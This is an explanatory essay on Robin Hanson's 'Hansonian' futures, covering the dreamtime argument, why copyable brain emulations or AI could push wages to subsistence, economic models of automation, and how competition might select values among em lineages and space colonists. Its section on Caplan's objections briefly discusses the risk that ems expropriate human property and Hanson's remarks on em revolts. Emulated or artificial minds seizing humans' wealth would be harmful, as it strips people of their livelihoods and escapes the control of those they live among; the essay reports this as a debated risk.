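# "Hansonian" futures: competition, subsistence wages and selected values in a world of copyable minds

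## What is a "Hansonian" future, and why does Hanson call the present a dreamtime?

A "Hansonian" future is one in which many independent agents compete for resources, new workers cost little to make, no authority can limit how many there are, and the competition lasts long enough for selection to act on the competitors. Wages should then fall to roughly what it costs to keep a worker running, and the population should come to consist of whichever kinds of agent multiplied fastest, whether or not anyone wanted that outcome. The term is named after Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *Book Review* (2016), a Slate Star Codex post on one of Hanson's books, also uses "Hansonian" to describe his style of thought, and people often use the word to mean his habit of explaining behaviour by hidden motives.

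All four conditions matter. A lone ruler over everything has nobody to compete with. Human workers take twenty years to raise, so an economy can outgrow its workforce and pay can rise for centuries. An authority able to cap reproduction can keep incomes high for as long as it holds power. If competition ends early, the competitors still hold roughly the values they began with. Hanson puts the most weight on whether such an authority exists. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he wrote that evolutionary reasoning can predict our descendants' behaviour only if they fail to coordinate during a crucial period. The prediction would fail if, for example, a strong central government held every space colonist to one standard personality for a million years.

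### Terms and texts

The worker in most of Hanson's scenarios is an em, short for emulation, which is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. In 1994 Hanson called it an upload and compared making one to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works. Ems matter economically because people can copy them. A firm with one excellent tax accountant em could have a thousand as soon as it paid for the hardware.

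A subsistence wage is pay that just covers the cost of keeping a worker alive and productive. A farm labourer in 1700 needed food, shelter and clothing, while an em would mainly need hardware, energy and cooling. Economic historians use a slightly different definition. Gregory Clark, in *The Logic of the Malthusian*, defines subsistence income as the income at which births equal deaths. By that definition, a population that marries late and has few children can live at subsistence and still eat well.

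In a "Malthusian" world, population grows until income per head falls to subsistence. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) traces the idea to Thomas Robert Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). If a village drains a marsh and gains a good field, everyone eats better for a while, but more children survive, and after a few generations the larger population consumes the extra grain.

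A multipolar world has many independent powers, none of which can settle what happens. A small-scale example is a fishery where boats from a dozen countries work the same waters and nobody can enforce a quota. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a single decision-making agency at the top level of a world a singleton. The fishery would have the equivalent of one if a single authority over all the boats were strong enough to stop any of them.

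Hanson has worked on these questions for more than thirty years. *If Uploads Come First* (8 March 1994) predicted that copying would set off a population explosion and drive wages down. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* examined which colonists a race to settle space would favour. Hanson announced that paper online on 17 March 1998, and its title page is dated 1 July 1998, though writers often misdate it to 2008. The 2008 text is *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a popular essay on the same theme for the collection *Year Million*. In it Hanson gave at least a 5 percent chance that his package of assumptions would apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants. The dreamtime essay followed in 2009. *The Age of Em*, his book about a society of ems, appeared on 1 June 2016, according to Hanson's publication list.

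### The dreamtime argument

In *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson (2009) took the word "dreamtime" from Aboriginal Australian belief, in which the events of the dreamtime establish a society's values, symbols and laws. He applied it to the present, which he described as a short, rich period when people can act on beliefs and values that do not help them survive or multiply.

The essay compares three eras. Our foraging ancestors lived near subsistence in a fragmented world where little changed. Hanson expects our distant descendants to live this way too, spread across space and split into countless local economies and cultures, with most discoveries already made. Our own era is a brief period of fast growth and global contact between the two.

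Income per head has risen lately only because total income has grown faster than population, and Hanson argues that this cannot last. If income doubled just once a century, far more slowly than today, it would double 10,000 times in a million years. That is growth by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹⁰, which Hanson rounds to 10³⁰⁰⁰. Our galaxy contains about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support some 10²⁹⁴⁰ economies the size of today's. Even about 233 doublings, which would take a little over 23,000 years at that rate, would require each atom to support one such economy.

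Hanson made a similar calculation using the modern growth rate in a passage of *Limits to growth* (2009) that Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes. If the economy doubled every fifteen years, it would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years, and each atom in the galaxy would on average have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living.

So at some point the economy will grow more slowly than people are able to multiply. They may not multiply that fast, since richer nations have fewer children, but Hanson replied that some subgroups don't follow this trend, such as the Hutterites (a communal Anabaptist people of the North American plains), the Hmong and the Mormons. If such groups keep growing, they will eventually make up most of the population and grow faster than the economy, and income per person will fall towards subsistence "unless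 strong central controls prevent it".

The rest of the essay is about why people in the dreamtime believe and want such unadaptive things ("adaptive" here means tending to make a lineage more common, whether or not the trait is good). The simplest reason is wealth. A forager who was badly wrong about which plants were safe soon died, but rich people can live long and happily with crazy beliefs because their wealth protects them from the consequences. Knowledge has also grown so fast that many people now think anything is possible.

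Other reasons come from evolved habits that no longer fit their surroundings. Humans deceive themselves in order to look good to one another, and Hanson argues that they do this more in good times, because allies and a good reputation are among the few investments that last until bad times return. This made sense when good times were short, but they now last whole lifetimes, and people spend heavily on medicine that does not make them healthier and schooling that does not make them more productive. Humans also evolved to be swayed by eloquence, and professional storytellers and advertisers are far more skilled at it than anyone their ancestors heard. Hanson's main example is the fall in family size, since people with unprecedented means to raise children have chosen to have few.

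Their descendants will have no such slack. Hanson says they will nevertheless be "basically happy", and in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* he adds that people who have only ever known a hard, competitive life can find value and nobility in it. The claim that they will be happy is the weakest in the essay, which argues for its other claims but not for this one. It matters because a reader who doubts it will see the same forecast as a catastrophe.

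### Does poverty follow from the limit?

The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague, disputed the arithmetic on Econlib (2009). He argued that economics is about value, not matter, so if people accept vivid virtual goods in place of real ones, a shortage of atoms need not stop everyone from ruling a simulated utopia. Hanson replied in *Limits to growth* that virtual pleasures, however enjoyable, are unlikely to be worth such astronomical multiples of present life. In the comments on *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a post listing ways to escape his conclusion, he conceded that he cannot prove that future physics will limit value per atom and can only estimate from the physics we have. That estimate seems good enough, because virtual goods might add a few dozen doublings of value, while the calculation involves thousands.

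But a ceiling on growth does not by itself make anyone poor. If the population stops growing when the economy does, everyone can stay as rich as they were. Incomes fall to subsistence only if people are also free to have as many children as they like, and a desire for large families passes reliably from parents to children for a very long time.

Some of Hanson's examples of inheritance have held up better than others. He noted in 1994 that Hutterite families had averaged nine children for a century, but their birth rate had been falling since the 1960s. It had dropped from more than ten births per woman to 4.8 by 1990, according to Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*, and the number of colonies rose by only 12.6 percent between 2009 and 2024. American Mormons had 3.31 children per woman in 1981, compared with 1.81 nationally, but Religion News Service's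 *The incredible shrinking Mormon American family* (2019) describes their families as shrinking too. The Amish are a better case for him. *Amish fertility in the United States* puts their fertility at around six children per woman, and their numbers double about every twenty years.

A group of 58,000 people, about the present number of Hutterites, would pass ten billion in some 350 years if it doubled every twenty years. That is a very short time compared with a million years. But this calculation assumes that the children stay in the group. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Research Note*, worked out what happens when some leave. Let *F* be the number of daughters an average woman in the high-fertility group has, and *p* the share of them who keep the group's habits. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever *p* × *F* is less than 1. With 1.2 daughters each and 80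 percent of them staying, the product is 0.96, so the group shrinks by 4 percent each generation even though its women have more than enough daughters to replace themselves. The total population can shrink even when some outsiders' children join the group. Arenberg and colleagues also found fertility falling in all but two of 48 mostly developing countries, which together account for 60 percent of the world's births.

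For today's Amish, the formula supports Hanson. Six children means about three daughters, and Amish communities retain 85 to 90 percent of their young, so the product is above 2.5. The main doubt is whether any group can keep that up. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* reviews a model in which faithfully inherited preferences for large families always win eventually, unless people keep inventing new ways of life that favour small ones. Hanson's argument requires only one group to maintain high fertility, which over a million years is more plausible than every group giving way, as his critics' argument requires. Over the next two or three centuries, the critics have the stronger case. Ems would strengthen Hanson's case, because a copy starts with its original's preferences and needs no upbringing.

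Freedom to reproduce is the more doubtful assumption. A reader commenting on the dreamtime essay objected that whoever is in charge will restrict reproduction wherever it causes them problems, so crowded, poor regions of the universe might exist alongside regions whose inhabitants don't want to multiply or aren't allowed to. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* adds that communities with strong enough defences could limit their own numbers and keep everyone else out. Hanson replied that his claim concerns the median income of everyone, which a few rich, closed communities would not raise. Caplan reported on Econlib that he and Hanson had largely agreed in conversation that the small minority of descendants who are still human might stay well off, while the machines that vastly outnumber them earn subsistence. These replies don't address a single power that governs everywhere. Hanson's essay had already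 made an exception for that case, so the remaining dispute is over how likely such a power is, which calculations about the number of atoms can't settle.

### From dreamtime to cultural drift

In 2024, Hanson asked how he had come so close to his present view in the 2009 essay and still missed it. He concluded that the delusions had distracted him. He had seen that the modern world had far less cultural variety and much weaker selection, and that behaviour had become less adaptive, but he had overlooked how fast norms were now changing from within. Because he was comparing three long eras, he had also given little thought to how things might get worse during the middle one, or to how painful a return to strong selection could be.

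Hanson uses the term "cultural drift" for shared norms now changing faster than selection can correct them. Humans prosper by copying one another, but he argues that copying keeps a culture adaptive only while there are many different cultures, the bad ones fail, and neither the environment nor the culture's own norms change too quickly. He told The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025) that in the 1700s there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and that poverty, war and famine kept them under heavy selection. Since then they have merged into nations, and the nations into something close to one world culture, which is rich, peaceful and inclined to honour those who change it. Technology and business practice still evolve well because individuals can vary them and failures disappear, but hardly anyone can change norms about marriage, schooling or family size alone, and cultures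 now rarely die.

In the 2009 essay, the dreamtime could last until growth ran out, thousands of years from now. Because of cultural drift, Hanson now expects falling birth rates to shrink the population and halt innovation within 50 to 100 years, and insular, high-fertility groups such as the Amish to repopulate the world over the following centuries. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written after an interview with Hanson, accepts much of his diagnosis but doubts his forecast. The link between fewer people and less innovation rests on growth models such as that of the economist Charles Jones, who warned that his results "are not a forecast", and specialised research institutions may matter more than the number of people. Hanson allows that cheap human-level AI could keep the economy growing as the population falls, provided it arrives in time.

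## Why would wages fall to subsistence once minds can be copied?

Cheap artificial workers would also bring subsistence wages much sooner, perhaps a few years after the first ems rather than thousands of years from now. Hanson argued this in *If Uploads Come First*. He guessed that designing human-level AI from scratch might be so hard that scientists would first learn to model single brain cells or synapses well enough to make an em. Human labour would then still be scarce and well paid when the first em appeared, and anyone who could supply more of it would make a lot of money. Hanson based the guess on nine years in AI research and admitted that many AI researchers disagreed.

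### The contract lawyer

Hanson's main example is an em who works as a contract lawyer. She has no special wish for more people like herself, but someone offers to pay for a copy. The copy would have her skills and memories, but she would keep her job, her spouse and any paintings she owned. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living.

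A copy doesn't need savings, because a lender can buy its computer and body and collect repayments out of its wages. As long as the going wage exceeds the em's minimum plus the repayments, both the lender and the em have a reason to make another copy, so they keep making copies until the wage falls to that level.

Most ems might refuse such offers, but a few willing ones are enough, because each can make as many lawyer copies of itself as the market will take. Hanson requires only that there be too many willing ems for them to conspire to keep wages high. The lawyers who refused lose their jobs, and a large fraction of contract lawyers end up being copies of one person. The same happens more slowly in trades where no em has experience, because ems enter them only once wages are high enough to repay the cost of learning the work.

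Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose a lawyer earns 100,000 a year, one em will do the same work for 8,000 (including repayments), and the elasticity of labour demand is 2, meaning that employers hire about 2 percent more lawyers when the wage drops by 1 percent. If the elasticity stays constant, the number of lawyers employers want at wage *w* is

*N* = *N*₀ × (100,000 / *w*)²

where *N*₀ is the original number. Copying stops when *w* reaches 8,000. The wage is then 12.5 times lower, so there are 12.5², or about 156, times as many lawyers. Each earns 92 percent less, but their total pay is 12.5 times higher. With an elasticity of 0.5, employers want only about 3.5 times as many lawyers, and total pay falls to about 28 percent of its old level. The wage ends up at 8,000 in both cases. If a richer economy later needs more contracts, that raises the number of copies and leaves the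 wage where it was, whereas human lawyers could charge more until law schools caught up.

A monopoly could keep the wage somewhat higher. Hanson noted that a family of copies might decide centrally how many to make, much as software companies charge more than a copy costs them to recover development costs. In the example with an elasticity of 2, a family without competitors would profit most by charging 16,000, twice its minimum but still 84 percent below the old wage.

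Hanson described two limits at which copying could stop. At a values limit, almost no capable em thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. At a subsistence limit, ems can't live on less, because a cheaper life would reduce their output so much that they could no longer pay for even that life. If hardware, energy and cooling cost 3,000 a year in the example, 8,000 is a values limit, because the em could survive on less but doesn't want to. An em content with 5,000 would displace it, and one content with 3,100 would displace that one. Hanson expected wages to fall past the values limit in this way, because the ems willing to work for the least would multiply most.

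A fall in wages to the values limit is much easier to defend than a fall to subsistence, because it requires only a few willing ems and ordinary competition. A fall to subsistence also requires people who are very capable and happy to work for almost nothing, or enough time for selection to produce them.

### What would ordinary humans live on?

Human lawyers would also have to work for 8,000, which in a rich country would not cover food and rent. But ems need computers, buildings, power and loans, and humans would own these at the start. An em near subsistence would spend nearly everything it earns on them, so most of its pay would go to their owners. Hanson argued that people with an even spread of assets, including shares in firms that lend to ems, could stop working and still get richer.

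Lenders would have to get their money back, however. Hanson suggested they could refuse credit to any em whose copy had deliberately defaulted, or lend to a whole family of copies at once, if the law allowed it. People would also need to own something besides their ability to work. He advised readers to diversify into mutual funds and real estate, look for ways to sell a fraction of their future wages, and otherwise save more. More than twenty years later, in *The Age of Em*, a talk based on his book, he warned that people without assets, insurance or some sharing arrangement would run out of money and starve. He guessed that some places would prevent this and others would not.

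If voters demanded action, Hanson wanted politicians to tax ems and compensate the losers rather than ban copying. He conceded in a footnote that if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. He thought a ban would only delay ems until some other country made them. Computers would get cheaper in the meantime, so the change would be more sudden, and copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every job.

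Hanson also considered whether ems might seize everything. He wrote that short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but they have tall friends and would have to wonder which group was next. Revolts are more common among people who live apart from society, such as slaves. Hanson therefore wanted ems to live, work, borrow and trade alongside humans, and warned against treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily. Following that advice would limit how much his proposed tax could raise for people who had lost their wages.

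### What *The Age of Em* adds

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expanded the 1994 sketch into a description of a whole society. He assumed that ems are cheap but hard to modify and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, then applied standard results from economics and other fields. He expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware and utilities once about a thousand humans have become ems competing for jobs and engineers have found about a thousand useful tweaks to their minds. Ems might work twelve hours of each subjective day, but they need not go hungry or fall ill, and they spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds that cost very little to run.

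Hanson calls all the copies of one human a clan. The book's summary predicts that most wages will go to the thousand most productive clans, though in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) he said that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans. Both sources put an em's typical speed at a thousand times a human's. Running an em faster raises its hourly cost in proportion to its speed, so the cost of each task stays about the same.

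In the book's summary, the economy doubles every few weeks, and Hanson uses one month for later calculations. One reason to expect such fast growth is that existing machines, such as 3D printers, could plausibly build copies of themselves in weeks or months. The other is that growth has sped up sharply twice before. In his talk, Hanson put the economy's doubling time at about 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 for farmers and 15 today, which means growth sped up by a factor of about 250 and then about 67. Another jump of either size would cut the doubling time to between three and twelve weeks. Two jumps are very little evidence, and Hanson called the pattern a weak clue.

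Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two in human time, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years. If the economy doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in one year and nearly 17-million-fold in two. Even a small investment that kept pace would make its owner enormously rich, but people who began with nothing to invest would get no such returns.

Hanson puts the odds that his forecast is completely accurate at less than one in a thousand, according to Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview about the book. He claimed more modestly that the analysis would be useful in at least 30 percent of future situations if its key assumptions held, and in at least 10 percent regardless.

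### Caplan's objections

Bryan Caplan attacked the book in a series of posts in June 2016. He did not dispute that a large supply of substitutes for human workers would lower wages. According to Hanson's *Caplan Debate Status*, the very limited supply of such substitutes keeps wages high today, and Caplan expected something worse than low pay if that supply grew.

Caplan first objected to the growth forecast, writing on Econlib (2016) that even if ems arrived, one in a million was a generous probability for the economy doubling monthly, because zoning, regulation and scarce resources would slow it. Hanson replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry, and that a nation might remove obstacles if doing so let it dominate the world. Caplan answered that faster growth runs into more obstacles. He is probably right that the monthly figure is among the least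 secure in the book, but wages can fall without it, because they depend on how fast ems multiply compared with the demand for their work. A shortage of land or factories would push wages down sooner, and only a shortage of em hardware would keep them up.

Caplan also expected firms to copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life, and to keep them as slaves under threat of pain. Hanson said that most people in history were not slaves, that threats of pain help only with routine physical work, and that low wages leave little profit in owning an em. Caplan objected that research on motivation is about workers who can quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked quickly in fear of death.

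Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book. Caplan commented on 23 passages and judged the book 80 percent wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four of the passages and counted disagreements in 12 of the other 19, or 63 percent. Half of those disagreements came from Caplan's view that ems would be robot-like. The dispute matters much more for how ems would live than for what their work would cost. Slave owners would still have to pay for hardware and electricity, and since they could copy an em without its consent, its values could not keep the cost of its work above that level.

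Caplan's point about human property is harder to answer. In his first post on Econlib, he calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humans, the risk would be about 40 percent per human year, because ems would live through millennia in that year. He would need about a hundred generations per human year to get that figure. If ems ran at a thousand times human speed and a generation lasted thirty subjective years, there would be about 33, and the risk would be 15 percent, which is still alarming. Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" that humans would keep their wealth, and could say little about what would happen after the em era.

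### What carries over to AI?

Neither ems nor AI that can replace people in all work exists yet, but AI has advanced so much faster than brain emulation that the 1994 paper's guess that ems would come first now looks doubtful. Most of the wage argument does not depend on that guess. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, predicted that wages would fall with any copyable machine that factories can make quickly and that can replace workers in most jobs. He used brain emulation only for his further predictions about the ems' personalities and habits.

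The prediction is less certain for machines that differ greatly from people. Hanson told MIT IDE that ems are such close substitutes for humans that if they are much better at any jobs, they are probably better at almost all of them. When machines are very unlike humans, humans and machines can more plausibly each keep many jobs that they do best. So today's AI could take over much of office work without pushing everyone's wages down to the cost of running it.

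In *AI is Acceleration*, a post from early 2026, Hanson expects human wages to fall to AI subsistence levels, "well below human levels", if AI becomes able to replace almost all human labour. He thinks AI would only hasten a return to subsistence that would happen anyway, and he advises workers to insure against suddenly losing their jobs.

But an AI that a company owns as software receives no wage, and the income from its work goes to the company. The company need not persuade it that a copy's life would be worth living, so again there is no values limit, and "AI subsistence" means the cost of chips, electricity and cooling. If several companies sell equally good AI, competition will push the price towards running costs, and much of the money will go to whoever owns the scarce chips and power. A company far ahead of its rivals could charge almost as much as a human worker would and keep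 the difference between that price and its running costs.

### Could human wages fall below human subsistence?

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, gave the AI version of the argument in a standard economic model. By AGI he meant technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical ones. Output *Y* depends on technology *A*, labour *L* and capital *K*, and the wage equals the extra output from one more worker:

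*Y* = *A* *L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ

wage = *a* *A* *L*ᵃ⁻¹ *K*ᵇ

Since *a* is less than 1, more workers mean a lower wage unless capital or technology grows too. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4. If AI multiplies the workforce by ten while capital stays the same, the wage falls by 60 percent. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage returns to its old level. Barnett's long-run case therefore depends on an input in fixed supply, such as land. If land's share is 0.1, capital's is 0.3 and labor's is still 0.6, a thousandfold increase in both workers and capital halves the wage, though doubling *A* would offset this.

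Barnett accepts that technology might win this race for many years. But he argues, as Hanson does in the dreamtime essay, that physical limits must eventually stop such growth, and he expects wages to fall after that. In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below human subsistence because workers would die and labour would become scarce. AI removes this floor if it can work on less than a human needs. Barnett put the chance that wages would fall below human subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

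Some economists expect comparative advantage to protect workers, since people can gain from trade even if AI is better at everything. Barnett replied that this guarantees some gain from trade but not a wage that buys enough food. A better objection, from critics of his article, was that he counted AI as extra labour when it might act more like capital, and more capital has usually raised wages. They also expected people to move into managing AI, and doctors and other licensed professionals to keep their jobs for a long time. That is plausible while AI still needs human help, which Barnett's definition of AGI rules out. The critics' case is therefore strongest for the coming years and Barnett's for a fully automated economy, so his 20-year estimate is the hardest part of his argument to support.

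Even full automation would not necessarily make wages collapse. Restrepo (2025), *We Won't be Missed*, finds that wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker. If the computers that could replace an accountant would bring in 30,000 a year doing something else, the accountant can still earn about that much. Wages fall below human subsistence only if computing power becomes cheap enough, or if land and food become expensive enough.

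Other models give different results partly because they leave humans different work to do. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, assume that AI can take over "intelligence" tasks, which people can do remotely, but not physical ones. In their main simulation, wages first rise because AI makes the economy more productive, then fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. If AI capital doubles every six months, wages instead rise and then level off. In their model, automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in intelligence jobs shrinks, so a shrinking share is an early warning sign.

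*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a gloomier result for work that humans still do. If tasks complement one another, the economy needs more of the tasks that AI does badly, which helps workers at first. But doing those tasks also produces the data from which AI learns them, so wages eventually stagnate. Wages grow without limit only if tasks can replace one another easily enough.

Studies based on existing economies are more optimistic. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that further automation would raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they examined, even as workers' share of output fell. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that AI lowers wages only if it replaces labour more easily than any existing estimate suggests. Those estimates come from economies in which production still requires human labour, so they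 are a poor guide to full automation. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models the approach to full automation, during which workers' income depends on whether AI raises their productivity faster than it takes over the tasks only people can do.

These models predict wages, which are only one source of income, so they don't settle how well people would live. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect most people to be vastly better off even if wages collapse, partly because of investment income. Their company, Mechanize, has a stake in automation. Their argument also has the same gap as Hanson's, since many people own very little. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) describes how automation could hurt those people. If people spend less overall on automated goods as these get cheaper, they can use the savings to bid for things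 that remain scarce, such as land and energy connections. Landowners would gain, but a tenant without investments could face a higher rent after losing a wage.

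## What would competition do to values, on Earth and in space?

Falling wages would also change which values are common among workers. Ems' reluctance to work for bare subsistence would hold wages up only while typical values stayed fixed, and in *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson expected those values to change. Human generations take decades and children often reject their parents' views, so for the last few centuries society has changed faster than selection could change people's values. Copying removes both obstacles because it is quick and passes on preferences intact.

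### Selection among copies

At first, competition could change which values are common without changing any individual's values. Suppose one em in a thousand agrees to be copied and to work for very low wages, and doubles its numbers every month, while the other 999 refuse. After ten months its copies are about half the population, and after twenty they are 99.9 percent of it. Hanson expected the values of a few early ems to dominate in much this way.

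Lenders would speed this up, because to get their money back they would look for capable people with what Hanson called "the most extreme and pliable values". He also thought someone might try drugs or even torture on copies, restarting from the same saved mind until something worked. He did not advocate this, and suspected that ordinary people vary enough to make it unnecessary. Once the most willing volunteers had filled the labour market, further change would depend on how far an em's values could drift with age or adapt to extreme conditions.

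Hanson expected selection to favour whatever gives a lineage (an em, its copies and their copies) the most wealth in the long run, because wealth buys new copies. An em who is reluctant to copy itself leaves a small lineage. One who copies itself for pleasure has more descendants for a while, but if those copies earn less than they cost, they drain the lineage's money and it ends up poorer and smaller.

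Leisure would therefore survive where it raises output. If an evening off improves the next day's work by more than the work missed, lineages that take evenings off will grow faster. Ems would give up what Hanson called "frills", meaning consumption that doesn't raise long-term productivity enough to cover its cost. Even small frills make a large difference when wealth compounds. If one lineage grows by 5 percent a year and another spends a little more on itself and grows by 4 percent, the first will be about 120 times as rich after 500 years. Hanson thought the wish for children might be the hardest value to change, but he expected selection to work against it too, because adult copies could supply fresh perspectives much more cheaply than children could.

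Attitudes to death would also change. Suppose a new copy costs 10 and has a one in ten chance of earning 200; otherwise it runs out of money and loses its hardware. A hundred copies cost 1,000 and earn about 2,000, so a lineage that makes them outgrows one that refuses, even though about ninety of the copies end. Hanson expected selection to favour ems who consider such an end not much worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk, since they lose only their experience since the last copying. Selection would favour this attitude because it helps a lineage grow, whether or not it is correct.

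A lineage can take such gambles because each copy's luck is separate and the results average out. Gambles with the whole family fortune don't average out this way. If a bet is equally likely to triple the stake or lose it, a lineage that stakes everything each round gains 50 percent per round on average, but has less than a one in a thousand chance of surviving ten rounds. One that stakes a quarter of its wealth each time grows by about 6 percent a round in the long run. Hanson's *Evolved Preferences* (1997) drew on work by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley, who found that asexual reproduction selects for investors who treat each doubling of their wealth as equally valuable, barely discount the future and hold accurate beliefs. Hanson predicted a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians" (people who update their beliefs by the rules of probability), unlike the reckless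 young men of science fiction.

Hanson's 1994 paper cites *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) for the general principle that selection shapes economic preferences. In Hansson and Stuart's model, everyone ends up with the preferences that maximise biological fitness, and the population reaches the maximum the environment can sustain. These people act as if they cared as much about future generations as about their own. Collins (2013) explains in *Natural selection and saving* that they save at the "golden rule" rate, which gives the highest steady level of consumption across generations. So selection can produce a crowded world of careful savers, which fits Hanson's claim that selection would not favour poverty for its own sake.

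Collins also points out that people in rich Western countries save far less than the golden rule requires. Selection may not have caught up with modern life, as the dreamtime argument would suggest, or the model may leave out something important, such as disasters that hit everyone at once.

The early sorting of volunteers is the more convincing part of Hanson's account, because it requires only that ems differ in their willingness to be copied and control their own copying. Selection for long-run wealth also requires lineages to keep what they earn and pass on their habits over many rounds of copying. Hanson's later work on cultural drift weakens the case for this second kind of selection. In 1994 he thought that, with reliable copying, ideas picked up from other people would interfere little with selection, but ems who work together would still share a culture that could drift.

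### The race between the stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson applied similar reasoning to colonists spreading through space. He wanted to improve the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, in which astronomers mostly relied on their own intuitions about how advanced societies behave. Carl Sagan and William Newman, for example, argued that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves and leave the galaxy to peaceful ones that expand slowly. Hanson instead modelled which colonists would reach new territory first.

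The colonists travel as seeds, which Hanson later said might be as small as a pollen grain or as large as a battleship. A seed lands at an oasis, such as a star, and builds up a colony over a time *s*. The colony then launches many new seeds, but collisions or breakdowns destroy most of them on the way.

Hanson assumes that whoever lands first owns the oasis, because it is hard to enforce property rights against seeds flying at a large fraction of the speed of light. Technology has stopped improving. Colonists' values vary, their colonies are free to act on them, and the wave has been spreading long enough for selection to decide who is at the front. The average number of a colony's seeds that survive the flight is then

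*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

where *R* is the resources the colony has built up by launch, *C* is the cost of each seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive a flight of distance *x*. The colony can afford *R*/*C* seeds, and one in every *A* gets through.

The time from one landing to the next, *T*, is the wait *s* plus the flight time. A lineage therefore advances at an average speed of *x*/*T*, and the lineages at the front are those that

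maximise *x*/*T*, with *G* at least 1.

If *G* is below 1, the lineage dies out. If it is above 1, the colonists can launch a little earlier or fly a little further, and some of their descendants will pull ahead. Competition at the front therefore pushes *G* down to 1, which means that on average only one of a colony's seeds survives to found another colony, however many it launches.

Toughness is very valuable when seeds fail so often. If the risk is the same for every light-year, halving it reduces *A* to its square root. A colony that needed a trillion ordinary seeds for one survivor would need only a million seeds that were twice as hardy, or a thousand that were four times as hardy. If it sent the million, it could spend a million times as many resources on each seed without spending more in total.

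The model also predicts that colonists would be extremely patient. Once the wave has settled into a steady shape, the value of landing a seed depends on how close it is to the front, not on the date. Colonists would value a landing at the front in a million years as much as one today, so they have unlimited patience for investments whose returns keep up with the wave, but they discount returns that arrive after the front has moved on. Hanson found that such colonists launch seeds only once growth at their oasis is slowing. If the first settlers followed the same strategy, they would not leave our solar system in earnest until its economic growth had begun to slow.

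### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Let *R* = *s*³, with *s* in centuries, and let *A* = e^(0.1*x*), with *x* in light-years, so that about a tenth of the remaining seeds fail in each light-year. Each seed costs 1 and flies at half the speed of light. Setting *G* to 1 gives *x* = 30 ln *s*. A flight of *x* light-years takes 2*x* years, so the lineage's speed, as a fraction of the speed of light, is

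*x*/*T* = 30 ln *s* / (100*s* + 60 ln *s*)

This is highest when *s* is about 2.72. The best colony waits 272 years, then launches about 20 seeds at oases 30 light-years away, and one seed survives. The wave advances at 0.0904 of the speed of light, less than a fifth of the seeds' speed, because the colonists spend most of their time growing.

Suppose another lineage keeps a tenth of its resources for art, comfort or anything else it values. Its best plan is to launch the same number of seeds over the same distance, but it needs 282 years to gather the resources for them. It advances at 0.0878 of the speed of light and is about 26 light-years behind after 10,000 years, which is less than the length of one flight. When the front has crossed a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide, about 3,300 generations after the start, this lineage is about 2,800 light-years behind.

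The generous lineage is only 3 percent slower, so in the model a modest difference in values becomes decisive only after a great many generations.

### Life at the front and behind it

Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* describes the people that a race to colonize space would select. Colonists at the front spend very little on luxuries, use up the resources of their oases without caring what happens there afterwards, and all behave much alike, because anyone with a slower strategy has dropped back. Those who fall behind gamble. They give up a middling speed for a chance of going much faster, at the risk of going much slower, because only luck can return them to the front.

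The "burning" in the earlier paper's title refers to what the colonists leave behind. Hanson compared the wave of colonisation to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning tree trunks mostly untouched. He suggested that aliens might have passed through our region in this way long ago, which would explain why a survey of 230 nearby sun-like stars found none with even 1 percent of its light intercepted by surrounding matter. But as he acknowledged, we would also see an empty region if no aliens had ever come. A better test would be to look for the other things he predicted, such as a distant wall of colonising activity, debris from failed seeds, or a shortage of resources that could support fast growth.

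In the 2008 essay, however, a lineage can leave a few colonists behind at old oases with almost no loss of speed. These colonists could fill the empty region and hold it indefinitely, because invading even a moderately developed oasis is not worthwhile. Selection at the front works only weakly against leaving them there, so Hanson thought their habits could be "somewhat arbitrary". Local competition might eventually favour some of those habits over others, but he did not try to work out which. Most of the colonised universe would eventually lie far behind the front, so the model's firm predictions about values would apply to only a small part of it.

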